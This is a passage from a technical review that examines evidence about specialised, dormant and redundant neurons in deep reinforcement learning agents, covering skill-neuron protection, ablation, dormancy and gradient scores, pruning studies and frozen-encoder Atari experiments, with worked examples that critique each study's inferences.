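The score doesn't show what the neuron responds to or whether it helps the agent succeed. A neuron that only registers an open drawer could score highly on the drawer task, because an open drawer counts as success. Uneven rates can also inflate the score. If the agent succeeds on 90 per cent of steps and an unrelated neuron is above its average on 90 per cent, the two will agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of steps.

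The team ranks all the hidden neurons together and calls the top fifth "RL skill neurons", so no layer has a fixed share. In a network with 2,304 hidden neurons, the top fifth is about 460, and most of them could be in one layer. The team tried several fractions on one pair of tasks and kept the one that gave the best performance, so the fraction is a setting of the method, not a count of the neurons that hold a skill.

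During training on the next task, the method multiplies each update to a skill neuron's incoming weights by 0.2 × (1 − Score). The weights of a neuron with a score of 0.9 therefore change at 2 per cent of the usual rate. Other neurons learn normally. On every tenth training step, the agent also trains on stored experience from earlier tasks (replay).

Each agent went through its sequence of tasks twice. On pairs of tasks, the full method had an average success rate of 90 to 96 per cent over the tasks learned so far, while none of the seven other methods exceeded 68 per cent. With four tasks, the full method reached 66 and 74 per cent. Protecting only the network that estimates returns worked slightly better than protecting only the policy network, and protecting both worked best.

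For the question of specialisation, the most useful results come from two control experiments, one without protection and one that protected random neurons:

| Pair of tasks | Replay only | Random neurons protected | Skill neurons protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and close a window | 81% | 78% | 90% |
| Open and close a drawer | 78% | 72% | 96% |
| Press a button, open a window | 70% | 72% | 95% |

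Protecting random neurons was no better than protecting none, so slowing down part of the network isn't enough to keep the old skill. The score must pick out neurons that matter for keeping it. Each condition had only three runs, and the results for random neurons on the drawer tasks varied widely, but protecting the skill neurons worked better in all three pairs.

This still doesn't show that a skill neuron is specialised for one task. A neuron that helps to steer the gripper would predict success both at opening a drawer and at pressing a button. Lan and colleagues didn't remove the skill neurons for one task and then test the agent on both tasks.

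### Do different tasks select the same neurons?

Lan and colleagues don't report how much the sets of skill neurons for different tasks overlap, although they could have calculated this from their scores. Jaccard similarity would measure this overlap too. Two random sets that each contain a fifth of the neurons would share 4 per cent of the network and together cover 36 per cent, so their similarity would be about 0.11. A much higher figure for opening and closing a drawer would suggest that the tasks share skills, while a lower one would suggest that the network uses separate neurons for them.

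On the pairs, the agents learned each new task to a success rate of 96 to 98 per cent while a fifth of their neurons hardly changed. The new skill may still use those neurons, because the method protects only a skill neuron's incoming weights, and unprotected neurons in the next layer can learn to use its output for the new task.

Some studies of continual learning do report overlap, but their methods assign neurons to tasks. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026), which studies classification rather than agents, typically finds similarities of 0.3 to 0.5 between tasks, meaning that two tasks with equal-sized sets share roughly half to two thirds of their neurons. In *Mastering Continual Reinforcement Learning through Fine-Grained Sparse Network Allocation* (2025), robot tasks with similar descriptions get similar parts of the network by design, so this sharing doesn't show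 what an ordinary network would do.

### An early ablation study

In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) began by damaging the network instead of examining its activity. They borrowed this method, ablation, from neuroscience and knew of no earlier work that had used it to interpret deep reinforcement learning agents. They trained agents on three tasks: swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart and balancing it, balancing a pole that starts upright on a cart, and swinging up a pendulum without a cart. The policy network had 400 neurons in its first hidden layer and 300 in its second.

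The team set groups of neighbouring neurons to zero, covering 5 to 90 per cent of a layer, and moved each group along the layer ten neurons at a time. On the cart swing-up task, removing either neurons 100–119 or neurons 270–289 from the first layer made the agent fail, but removing most other groups of 20 did little harm. In one case of first-layer damage, the agent swung the pole up, held it briefly, dropped it and tried again. In one case of second-layer damage, it dropped the pole, which then spun at high speed until the episode ended.

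Because the numbering is arbitrary, neurons 100–119 are effectively a random group, and a single important neuron among them could explain the failure. The overlapping groups offer a way to check this, since every neuron in 100–119 also belongs to either 90–109 or 110–129. If removing each of those groups on its own was harmless, the failure probably required losses in both halves of 100–119, as happens when backup units are removed along with the main ones. The paper doesn't give the results for these two groups separately.

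The effect of removing larger groups of units depended on the task. Removing up to half of the first layer generally did no harm to the agent that only balanced a pole, but removing 30 per cent usually harmed both swing-up agents. In the second layer, removing up to a third had little effect on the pendulum agent but usually harmed both cart agents. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer represents swinging up and the second represents controlling the cart. However, they compared agents trained separately on each task, and these networks might have used their layers differently. They didn't show that damaging the two layers of a single agent removes two different skills.

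They recognise that a neuron whose removal does no harm may be either unused or backed up by others. Removing some neurons improved the return, which they attribute to competition between neurons.

They also correlated each neuron's activity with the agent's actions. In the intact cart swing-up agent, these correlations were mostly weak. But while the agent balanced the pole, the whole layer alternated between two patterns of activity, one for each direction of movement. Direction therefore seems to be encoded across many neurons rather than by separate "left" and "right" neurons.

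### Could these methods find duplicates?

Labelling neurons by states gives evidence of their selectivity, and damaging them tests whether they have a causal role. A success score is not direct evidence of either, though protecting the high-scoring neurons showed that they mattered. A neuron can also look unimportant by one measure and be vital by another. Wu and Ren (2025), in *Local Reinforcement Learning with Action-Conditioned Root Mean Squared Q-Functions*, suggest that neurons may be specialised because they respond differently to different candidate actions. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, removing one neuron from a Pong agent cuts the score from +19.4 to +7.4, even though that neuron encodes value and barely distinguishes between actions.

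None of the three methods can identify duplicates reliably. The coin detectors C1 and C2 in the worked example's toy layer would get the same label, which hints that they are duplicates. In real layers, the number of matching labels depends on how long the labels can be. When Mu and Andreas allowed only one concept per label in a layer of 512 channels, 42 per cent of the labels were unique, and 15 channels had the label "pool table". With up to three concepts, 97 per cent were unique, and with up to ten, all of them were. Mu and Andreas see this as a sign of specialisation, but a long label can reflect tiny differences, so two channels that agree on 99 per cent of images may still get different labels.

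C1 and C2 would also get the same success score, but so could two otherwise unrelated neurons that both predict success. Removing groups of neighbours would reveal the pair only if C1 and C2 were in the same group, and even then it wouldn't show which neurons in the group were duplicates. Jiang and colleagues excluded neurons that were active in fewer than 5 per cent of states to filter out "dead or redundant units". This removes dead neurons, but not a pair of duplicates that are both active half the time. It may also remove a neuron that the agent needs only in rare emergencies.

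As with the maze agent's cheese channels, correlating the recorded activations would be a more direct test, and a layer of 64 neurons has only 2,016 pairs to compare. Correlations would also be better than on-off scores, because two neurons can be active in the same states but at unrelated strengths.

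## Large Atari agents: units that are inactive or can be removed

Jiang and colleagues excluded rarely active neurons before labelling the rest. Researchers who train larger agents count such neurons, because a layer with many of them has unused capacity and may be losing its ability to learn. Others delete most of a network's weights and check whether the agent still plays well. Much of this work began with Atari agents, but some recent evidence comes from simulated robots and from Procgen, a collection of procedurally generated games that includes CoinRun and Maze.

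### Scoring a quiet unit

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the usual measure. A unit's dormancy score is its mean absolute activation divided by the average for its layer:

sᵢ = mean|hᵢ| / ((1/H) × Σₖ mean|hₖ|)

Here hᵢ is the activation of unit i, H is the number of units in the layer, and the means are taken over a batch of observations. The scores in a layer average 1. A unit counts as dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold τ.

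Take an invented layer of five units in a Seaquest agent:

| Unit | Activation | Mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 on every frame | 5 | 2.5 |
| B | varies with the submarine's depth | 4 | 2.0 |
| C | varies with the number of enemies | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| D | 10 on the 1 per cent of frames with low oxygen, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| E | 0 on every frame | 0 | 0 |

The layer's average is 2, so D scores 0.1/2 = 0.05. Only E is dormant when τ is 0 or 0.025, but D is dormant too when τ is 0.1. Sokar and colleagues used all three thresholds in different experiments, and other studies use different ones, so percentages from different papers are hard to compare.

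### Dormant units accumulate during training

In the 2023 study, the share of units with a score of exactly zero rose steadily as DQN agents trained on Atari games. The same happened in agents that control simulated robots. In the last hidden layer, units that became dormant mostly stayed dormant. This is expected in a network that uses ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A unit whose output is zero on every observation receives no gradient, so its incoming weights stop changing.

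Sokar and colleagues also deleted dormant units during training, and the agents went on learning just as well, with no drop in their scores. This is informative because deleting a unit that always outputs zero can't change the network's output, but it could have impaired later learning.

The main cause seems to be that an agent's training targets keep changing, because they depend on the agent's own estimates. To test this, the team trained an image classifier with fixed labels, and the number of dormant units fell during training. When the team instead reshuffled the labels every 20 passes through the data, the number jumped at each reshuffle. Agents that trained on a fixed set of recorded games still developed dormant units, but the number fell when the team also gave them fixed random targets.

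More frequent training updates produced more dormant units and worse play. The proposed remedy, ReDo, periodically gives dormant units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the network's output hardly changes. ReDo improved the DQN agents, especially those that updated often. Recycling random units, or the most active ones, caused performance to collapse, so in these networks the dormancy score identified units that the agent could do without.

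### Where the dormant units are

Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made every layer of a Rainbow agent four times as wide. At the end of training on Atari games, a large share of the dense neurons were dormant (τ = 0.001), but few encoder units were. The widened agents also played worse than agents of normal width. Widening only the first dense layer, until the network had as many weights as the fully widened one, reduced performance almost as much.

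In the usual design, each neuron in that layer has a weight for every position in every channel of the encoder's output. Global average pooling replaces each channel's grid with its average, so each neuron needs 1 weight for a 12 by 12 channel instead of 144. With pooling, the widened agents had fewer dormant neurons and much better scores.

*Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern in layer-by-layer counts from Procgen agents. It compared networks with and without pooling at several image sizes. In one version without pooling, each of the 256 dense neurons has 13,824 inputs, and this layer contains 80 per cent of the network's weights. With pooling, each neuron has 96 inputs, and the layer contains less than 3 per cent of the weights. Yet the share of dormant neurons in this layer was about the same in both networks. The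 networks differed much more in the second to fifth convolutional layers, near the input, where dormant channels accumulated only in the network without pooling.

Those layers belong to residual blocks, like those in the maze agent. For an input x, such a block outputs:

y = x + f(x)

If the channels that compute f output only zeros, then y = x and the block passes its input on unchanged. In effect, the network has learned to skip the block. Trumpp and colleagues suspect that the very large dense layer disturbs the gradients that reach these early layers, but they did not test this.

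The two studies' results may be compatible. Both studies widened the same encoder design, in which the second to fifth layers together have only 16 per cent of the channels. If half of those channels were dormant and all the others were active, only 8 per cent of the whole encoder would be dormant. The overall percentage can therefore be low even when some layers are largely dormant. The studies also used different games and training algorithms, either of which could have affected the results.

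The dense layer has 256 neurons with or without pooling, so equal shares of dormant neurons mean equal numbers, although Trumpp and colleagues say that the layer without pooling has many more in absolute terms. Each dormant neuron does leave more incoming weights unused without pooling (13,824) than with it (96).

The number of dormant units also depends on the task. In networks without pooling, larger images led to more dormant units when the agents trained on 200 easy levels, but slightly fewer when they trained on harder levels. A unit that is dormant on one task might therefore be active on a harder one.

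### Quiet units that matter and active units that don't

In the five-unit layer, unit D has a low score because it is active on only 1 per cent of frames. If its outgoing weights make the agent surface when oxygen is low, deleting it could make the agent suffocate. Unit A has the highest score but carries no information, because its activation is always 5. Deleting A and adding 5 times each of its outgoing weights to the corresponding bias in the next layer would leave the network's function unchanged.

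The score also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose the engineer multiplies D's incoming weights and constant by 20 and divides its outgoing weights by 20. The network's output stays the same on every frame, but D's mean activation rises from 0.1 to 2 and its score from 0.05 to 0.84.

A small batch of observations may also contain no frame that activates D. Sokar and colleagues scored units on batches of 64. If each frame has an independent 1 per cent chance of showing low oxygen, 53 per cent of batches have no such frame (0.99⁶⁴), and D looks completely dead in them. The team found about the same percentage of dormant units with batches of 32 to 1,024, but they used a threshold of 0.1, which classes D as dormant even in a very large batch. The deletion experiment is more reassuring, because the agents' scores should have dropped if many of the deleted units had been like D.

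Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, argue that low activation is a poor criterion in modern networks for three further reasons:

- Residual blocks add several signals together. If one branch contributes 3 and another −2.9, the sum is 0.1. A measurement taken after the addition shows a quiet unit, although both branches matter.
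- Zero isn't special for every activation function. A sigmoid unit, whose output lies between 0 and 1, can be stuck at 1 and look very active.
- Normalisation layers rescale a unit's value using the values of the other units in its layer, so the result no longer reflects that unit alone.

Their alternative has the same form as the dormancy score but uses gradients:

Gᵢ = mean|∂L/∂hᵢ| / ((1/H) × Σₖ mean|∂L/∂hₖ|)

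L is the training error, so a unit has a low score if changing its activation would barely change that error. The score is meant to identify units that have stopped learning, whatever their output. In a plain ReLU network, the two criteria classify dead units the same way, provided the gradient is taken at the unit's input, before ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

Selecting units by low activations and by small gradients gave different results in a residual network that controlled a simulated walking dog. Resets based on low activations often affected units that still had large gradients, and missed many that had stopped learning. Liu and colleagues found that removing the units with small gradients did less harm than removing those with low activations.

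The gradient score can also make an important unit look inactive, because it measures learning rather than importance. Suppose the loss L is half the squared difference between the value estimate V and its target T, and a unit feeds V through a weight of 4. The gradient of L with respect to the unit's activation is then 4 × (V − T). When V equals T, this gradient is zero, but removing the unit would still change V by 4 times its activation. Unit D might also score low, because it gets a gradient only on the rare frames where it is active.

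### Deleting most of the weights

Pruning studies usually delete individual weights rather than whole units, so the percentage of weights deleted doesn't show how many units remain in use. In the standard DQN design, each of the 512 dense neurons has 3,136 incoming weights. Deleting 95 per cent of these weights evenly leaves each neuron with about 157, and all 512 neurons can still work. Deleting the same share by removing whole neurons would leave only about 26 neurons.

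The best-known result for Atari is in *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network* (Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro, 2024). Their method deletes the weights closest to zero, starting a fifth of the way through training and stopping at four fifths. If p is the fraction of this pruning period that has passed and s is the final share of deleted weights, the share deleted so far is

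s × (1 − (1 − p)³)

With s = 0.95, the network has already lost 83 per cent of its weights halfway through the period.

The team tested this on 15 games, using DQN agents with convolutional layers three times the normal width. Deleting 90 or 95 per cent of the weights improved scores by 33 per cent, and deleting 99 per cent left them unchanged. Wider networks played worse without pruning but better with it, and the pruned wide agents scored about 60 per cent higher than DQN agents of normal width. This is partly because tripling the width of two successive convolutional layers multiplies the weights between them by nine, so pruning 95 per cent of those weights leaves 45 per cent of the normal number.

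Pruning did little for DQN agents with the original small network, and nothing for agents with only 100,000 steps of experience. Sokar and Castro later found that in networks with widened dense layers, making only those layers sparse worked better than making the whole network sparse. This held for three ways of choosing the connections, and it fits their finding that most of the dormant units were in the dense layers.

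In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) deleted weights at random before training, instead of keeping those that training had made large. On four hard tasks with simulated bodies, such as a running dog, networks of 109 million weights performed better the more weights they lost, up to 90 per cent, the highest level tested. Returns rose by as much as 40 per cent. Networks of 4.5 million weights improved slightly with light pruning but did much worse with heavy pruning. With 90 per cent of its weights deleted, the large network still has about 11 million, more than twice as many as the unpruned small one.

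Having fewer connections must have improved the training itself, because the deleted weights were chosen at random and not for being useless. The large dense networks developed many dormant units in the part that estimates returns, and the sparse ones largely avoided this. Deleting weights therefore left more units active, which is another reason to count weights and units separately.

One might expect agents that learn several tasks at once to need more of their weights. *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Todorov, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues, 2025) compared three designs on five grid-world tasks. The first shares most of its layers among the tasks, the second combines several subnetworks called experts, and the third also combines experts but trains them to represent different things. The scores below are fractions of the maximum reward. "Rewired" networks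 stay sparse throughout training but periodically replace some of their connections.

| Design | Dense | Gradually pruned | Rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared layers | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Experts | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Experts pushed apart | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Only the gains for shared layers clearly exceed the uncertainty. The third design gained almost nothing from pruning and did somewhat worse with rewiring. On ten robot tasks from Meta-World, pruning only the policy network raised the success rate from 73 to 81 per cent, while pruning the value network as well raised it only to 75 per cent. The amount of surplus therefore differs between parts of the same agent.

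### Did the surplus help the agent learn?

A trained network that works without 95 per cent of its weights may still have needed some of them earlier in training to find a good strategy. The Atari experiments with gradual pruning can't rule this out, because the network keeps all its weights for the first fifth of training. Similarly, a unit that is dormant late in training may have been useful when it was active earlier.

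In the random pruning experiments, the deleted weights were missing from the start, so the large networks didn't need them at any stage of training. But Ma and colleagues also found that a large sparse network did better than a smaller dense one with the same number of weights, so extra width can help even when most of the possible connections are missing. Researchers could test whether dormant units had helped earlier in training by counting the live units in each layer of a trained agent, then training a new agent with layers of that width. If the new agent learned less well, the units that later went dormant had probably contributed.

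A robot experiment in the 2023 study gives some indication of how wide the layers need to be. Recycling dormant units did not improve performance when the hidden layers had 256 units, and Sokar and colleagues suggest that these networks already had more units than the tasks required. They then narrowed the layers for one of the tasks, a four-legged walker. With 128 units, the average return was 3,964 without recycling and 4,472 with it. With 64 units, it was 2,016 without recycling and 2,115 with it. The gains from recycling are within the margins of error, but going from 128 to 64 units roughly halved the return, so the agent could not do without half of its remaining units.

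### A reserve for later tasks?

In the robot-arm agents, protecting the skill neurons left enough capacity elsewhere for a second task. But dead units are of little use for learning something new, because ordinary training can't reactivate them. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found that agents that cycle through a series of Atari games lose their ability to learn good policies.

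Sokar and colleagues tested whether dormant units contribute to such a loss by training a DQN agent that had many of them to copy the estimates of a better agent. Its performance got worse during this training, while a network with fresh random weights kept improving. But the two networks differed in all their weights, so the dormant units may not have been responsible. ReDo is better evidence because it changes only the dormant units, and agents that used it learned more. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) cites earlier work in which the number of dead units did not reliably predict how well a network could still learn.

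### Active units can be redundant too

A layer without dormant units may still have many units that carry the same information. Todorov and colleagues saw this when they added layer normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer, to their multi-task agents. Very few units were dormant, but their activations overlapped heavily, and the layer's effective rank, roughly the number of independent patterns in its activations, fell sharply. The agent with shared layers scored only 0.33 on the five grid-world tasks, about half its score without normalisation.

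In DQN agents for the Atari game Demon Attack, the last hidden layer had 512 neurons and an average effective rank of 449, so most of the neurons can't be copies or weighted sums of the others. Recycling raised the average effective rank to 471.

Neither the dormancy count nor the effective rank shows whether the active units are specialised. If 100 of a layer's 512 units are dormant, the other 412 could include separate detectors for enemies, bullets and walls, or each could respond to a different mixture of all three. The dormancy count would be the same in both cases, and the effective rank could be equally high. Distinguishing the two cases would take tests like the one on CoinRun's buzzsaw detector.

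## Atari agents with a fixed random encoder: how few units a task needs

In the agents discussed so far, the encoder learns along with the later layers, so it is hard to tell why some of their neurons become inactive. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, July 2026) avoids this problem by giving Atari agents an encoder that never learns. One agent played Pong well with only three active neurons in a layer of 64. Norton took the number of active neurons as a measure of a game's complexity, then published experiments in November that undermine this interpretation.

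### Learning from a random encoder

The encoder has the three convolutional layers of the standard DQN design, with random weights that stay fixed. It turns each stack of four frames into 3,136 numbers. These go to a dense layer of 64 neurons, then to a second dense layer of 64, and then to the policy and value outputs. PPO trains only the layers after the encoder. For comparison, Norton also trained agents whose encoder was trained.

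The output of random filters still changes when the ball moves, even though the filters aren't designed to detect anything. In the November study, Norton fitted weighted sums of the encoder's 3,136 outputs to the positions of the ball and the paddles in Pong. On new frames, the fits explained between 83.2 and 98.5 per cent of the variation in those positions, so the outputs contain most of the information that the dense layers need.

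Earlier work showed that small networks can play Atari games if something else processes the image. *Playing Atari with Six Neurons* (2018) reports competitive results with up to a hundred times fewer neurons than usual. The researchers chose that network's size, whereas Norton's agents had 64 neurons in each dense layer and ended up using only some of them.

A neuron counts as active if its average output over 1,000 frames is above 0.01. Unlike the dormancy score, this threshold doesn't depend on the other neurons in the layer. The table shows the counts for the first dense layer.

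| Game | Active with a fixed encoder | Active with a trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1–11 | 58–64 |
| Breakout | 17–26 | 51–59 |
| Space Invaders | 42 | 61 |
| Freeway | 2–5 | 49–64 |

The Pong agents with the fewest active neurons played badly. Pong scores run from −21 to +21, and the five agents with only one or two active neurons scored between −11.5 and −0.9. Five other agents had three to eight active neurons and scored between +16.3 and +20.1, so three is the smallest number with which an agent played well. The Space Invaders figure comes from two runs, both with 42 active neurons.

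Agents with a fixed encoder also learned slowly. In Pong, they needed at least 8.9 times as many steps as agents with a trained encoder to raise their average score to zero.

### Keeping or removing the active neurons

Norton ran two kinds of ablation to check that the active neurons are the ones the agent uses. The "keep" test sets all the inactive neurons to zero, and the "remove" test sets the active ones to zero instead. Three Pong agents, with the same training but different random encoders, had 5, 7 and 11 active neurons and scored +14.1, +18.4 and +18.7. Keeping only the active neurons hardly changed their scores, while removing them cut every score to −21.

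The second result shows that the agent needs some information from the screen, but not that it needs all 11 neurons. If the other 53 always output zero, removing the 11 sets the whole layer to zero on every frame. The next layer then gets the same input whatever is on the screen, so the agent, which always picks its top-rated action in these tests, repeats a single action. The score also fell to −21 when Norton removed all 64 active neurons from agents with trained encoders. Some of the 11 neurons could still be duplicates or backups, and removing them one at a time and in small groups would help to find out.

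A neuron that is active only on rare frames, like the low-oxygen unit in the invented Seaquest layer, can count as inactive even if the agent relies on it. The "keep" test can detect this reliance, because setting such neurons to zero should then lower the score. In these agents, setting them to zero barely lowered it.

### Active neurons that Freeway agents don't need

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic. Cars push it back but don't end the game, so an agent that presses "up" on every frame gets about 65 per cent of the best possible score without looking at the screen. The next table shows what happened to some Freeway agents when Norton removed every active neuron in their first dense layer.

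| Encoder | Active neurons | Score | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | 4 | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| fixed | 2 | 22.7 | 21.1 |
| fixed | 1 | 22.2 | 21.5 |
| fixed | 5 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| fixed | 2 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| trained | 12 | 21.8 | 21.9 |
| trained | 16 | 21.9 | 22.0 |
| trained | 62 | 30–31 | 0.0 |

Five of these agents kept their scores or lost very little, so their active neurons were unnecessary, including all 16 in one agent with a trained encoder. A neuron can therefore be active without contributing to the agent's play. Another agent, which had a fixed encoder, had no active neurons and still scored 21.1.

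Norton's range of 2 to 5 for Freeway includes only the two agents with a fixed encoder whose scores fell to zero. But those agents had scored no better than agents that always press "up", so they may not have been using the screen. Suppose a neuron outputs about 5 on every frame and gives "up" 10 points, while "stay" always has 8, so the agent always goes up. With the neuron set to zero, the agent stays at the bottom and scores nothing, even though the neuron carried no information about the traffic. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average, instead of zero, would distinguish the loss of a constant signal from the loss of information.

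### Counting independent patterns

Two active neurons may carry the same information, so Norton also measured the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent ways a layer's activations vary. To calculate it, take the activations over many frames and find the direction in which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. If λᵢ is the variance along direction i, the ratio is

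PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

In a layer with four active neurons, each with a variance of 1, two might be identical coin detectors and two identical enemy detectors, with coins and enemies appearing independently. Each pair varies along a single direction with a variance of 2, so the variances along the four principal directions are 2, 2, 0 and 0, and the ratio is 4²/(2² + 2²) = 2. If all four neurons were independent, each variance would be 1 and the ratio would be 4²/4 = 4, though the number of active neurons would still be four.

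*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the ratio as a soft count of directions, because a direction with very small variance hardly affects it. For three directions with variances of 2, 2 and 0.1, the ratio is 2.1, while a strict count is 3.

A low ratio can occur without duplicate neurons. Four independent neurons with variances of 100, 1, 1 and 1 have a ratio of only 1.06 because one varies far more than the rest. The three neurons with low variance could still determine the agent's actions.

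For Breakout, Norton compares fixed-encoder agents, which have 17 to 25 active neurons and ratios between about 10 and 14, with a trained-encoder agent, which has 51 active neurons and a ratio of 3.6. Norton suggests this is because a trained encoder can supply the same useful signal to many neurons, while a fixed one can't create new features. If so, more neurons would be active with a trained encoder, but they would vary together.

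Two details weaken this contrast. The active neurons are in the first dense layer, while the ratio describes the output of the second. The ratio also depends on "sticky actions", a setting in which the game repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time.

| Breakout agents | Active neurons | Ratio, not sticky | Ratio, sticky | Score, not sticky | Score, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
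| Three with fixed encoders, trained without sticky actions | 20–24 | 7.7–11.6 | 9.9–10.8 | 221–351 | 26–130 |
| Three with fixed encoders, trained with sticky actions | 17–25 | – | 12.6–16.7 | – | 49–63 |
| One with a trained encoder | 51–56 | 8.9 | 3.6 | 388 | 298 |

Without sticky actions, the agent with the trained encoder has a ratio within the range of the others. With sticky actions, the ratios differ widely, but so do the scores. An agent that scores 50 sees different screens from one that scores 298, and this alone could change how the activations vary. A second agent with a trained encoder also had a low ratio with sticky actions (3.7), so the low ratio isn't unique to one agent.

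Chun and colleagues show that small samples make the ratio too low. In Norton's agents with fixed encoders, the Breakout ratios rose by 2.6 to 4.7 when the evaluation grew from 30 games to 100. Norton attributes this to the variety of situations in high-scoring play, but sampling bias could also contribute. Sampling bias can't explain the trained encoder's sticky-action figure, which fell from 9.6 to 3.6.

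In Pong, a higher ratio, meaning more independent patterns, went with better play in one group of agents and worse play in another. The three agents with 5, 7 and 11 active neurons had ratios of 9.6, 11.7 and 13.7, and their scores rose in the same order. Among nine agents with trained encoders, the four with ratios up to 12.6 scored at least +18, while the five with ratios of 17.7 or more scored below +15.

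### A Pong agent with three active neurons

One Pong agent reached a score of +19.2 during training with three active neurons in its first dense layer, numbers 42, 47 and 54. Norton used the Fisher ratio to measure how well each neuron distinguished between actions. This ratio compares the differences between a neuron's average activations for different actions with its variation within each action. A ratio near zero means the neuron's average activation is nearly the same whichever action the agent takes.

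| Neuron | Fisher ratio for actions | Correlation with value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.724 | 0.513 |
| 47 | 0.801 | 0.277 |
| 54 | 0.014 | 0.516 |

Norton concludes that neurons 42 and 47 mainly support the choice of action and that neuron 54 mainly encodes value. The division is less clear than that, because neuron 42 correlates with the value estimate as closely as neuron 54 does. Together, the three neurons explain 99.3 per cent of the variation in the value estimate. This is expected because the network calculates the estimate from this layer, and the other 61 neurons are almost silent.

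Removing neuron 54 cut the agent's score from +19.4 to +7.4. Norton attributes this to the policy and value outputs sharing the same neurons. An agent doesn't use its value estimate to choose actions after training, so neuron 54 must also affect the policy output for its removal to lower the score.

A neuron can do this and still have a Fisher ratio near zero. Suppose the right move is "up" when neuron 54 and another neuron are both high or both low, and "down" when only one of them is high. If each is high half the time, independently of the other, neuron 54 has the same average activation for both moves. Yet setting it to zero makes the agent choose wrongly half the time. Neuron 54 may instead supply a fairly constant signal that the next layer needs, as in the Freeway example. Replacing its activation with its average would help distinguish these explanations.

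The agent still won on average without neuron 54, so the remaining two neurons were enough for moderately good play. The study doesn't give scores for removing neuron 42 or neuron 47 alone. It also doesn't match any of the three neurons to an object on the screen, as Such and colleagues did with the submarine channel in Seaquest. The activations clearly separate "up" from the other moves. The distance between the average activations for "up" and "down" is 127.3, compared with only 20.5 between "down" and "stay".

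### The claim about complexity

Norton's July study proposes that the number of active neurons increases with the complexity of the task. It estimates that a player must track about 5 quantities in Pong, 10 to 15 in Freeway, 15 to 25 in Breakout and more than 40 in Space Invaders. Apart from Freeway, the number of active neurons rises in the same order.

These estimates are partly a matter of judgement. To support them, Norton cites the labelled game variables in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) and says that using its counts would keep the games in the same order. The published table puts them in a different order, with 6 variables for Pong, 7 for Space Invaders, 12 for Freeway and 35 for Breakout. Norton gives 10 for Breakout and 14 for Space Invaders. The labels are also not a good measure of complexity, because 31 of Breakout's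 variables are in a miscellaneous category that includes whether each brick is still there.

Norton also varied the width of the first dense layer in Pong. If agents used a fixed share of the layer, wider layers would have more active neurons.

| Neurons in the layer | Active neurons in each run |
|---|---|
| 32 | 5 |
| 64 | 3, 6, 8 |
| 128 | 5, 14 |

One agent with 128 neurons used no more of them than the agent with 32 did, so the number used isn't a fixed share of the layer. It may still grow somewhat with width, since the average rises from 5 to 5.7 to 9.5 and there were only six runs.

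Norton also argues for the claim by comparing Pong with and without sticky actions, which make the game less predictable. The agents had 3 to 8 active neurons without sticky actions and 5 to 11 when Norton introduced them gradually. This increase fits the claim, but an agent trained with sticky actions from the start had only 3.

Norton also notes that three neurons together have about 9,400 incoming weights, close to an earlier estimate that Pong needs 6,000 to 10,000 adjustable parameters. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) made that estimate in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* by training networks along a limited number of random directions in the space of all weights and looking for the smallest number that gave good results. The match depends on choosing the three-neuron agent, since an equally good agent with eight active neurons has about 25,000 incoming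 weights. All these agents also have trained weights in later layers, which these counts leave out.

### Why neurons die after a fixed encoder

In November, Norton proposed a different explanation for the counts, based on the inputs to the first dense layer. If these inputs are large and nearly the same for every frame, many neurons never switch on. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) had already worked out how this happens at the start of training in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*.

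In their example, one input is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero by about 1. A neuron with a weight of +0.01 on the large input gets +10 from it on every frame and is always on. A neuron with a weight of −0.01 gets −10, which the other inputs are too small to offset, so it always outputs zero. It is dead from the start and can't learn.

The relevant quantity is what Norton calls the offset:

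offset = length of the average input / √(sum of the inputs' variances)

Here the average input is a list with the average of each of the 3,136 numbers. A large offset means that the inputs form a tight group far from zero. For a layer with random weights, Simon and colleagues derive the share of neurons that start out dead:

share dead = Φ(−C / offset)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for 100,000 samples. The share approaches one half as the offset grows, because about half the random neurons point away from the average input.

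The offset varies between games because their screens look different. Pong has a bright background on which little moves, while Space Invaders has a dark background and many moving objects. A random encoder passes on roughly the same offset, since its weights are applied in the same way to the average screen and to the differences from it. Norton's formula for this effect came within 25 per cent of the measured median in all 44 conditions tested. The table shows offsets for raw pixels and medians over 24 random encoders. The active neuron counts come from the July results for Pong and from newer runs for the other games.

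| Game | Pixel values that change | Offset of pixels | Offset after encoder | Active neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6.3% | 25.05 | 27.54 | 1–11 |
| Breakout | 16.5% | 3.34 | 2.90 | 15–21 |
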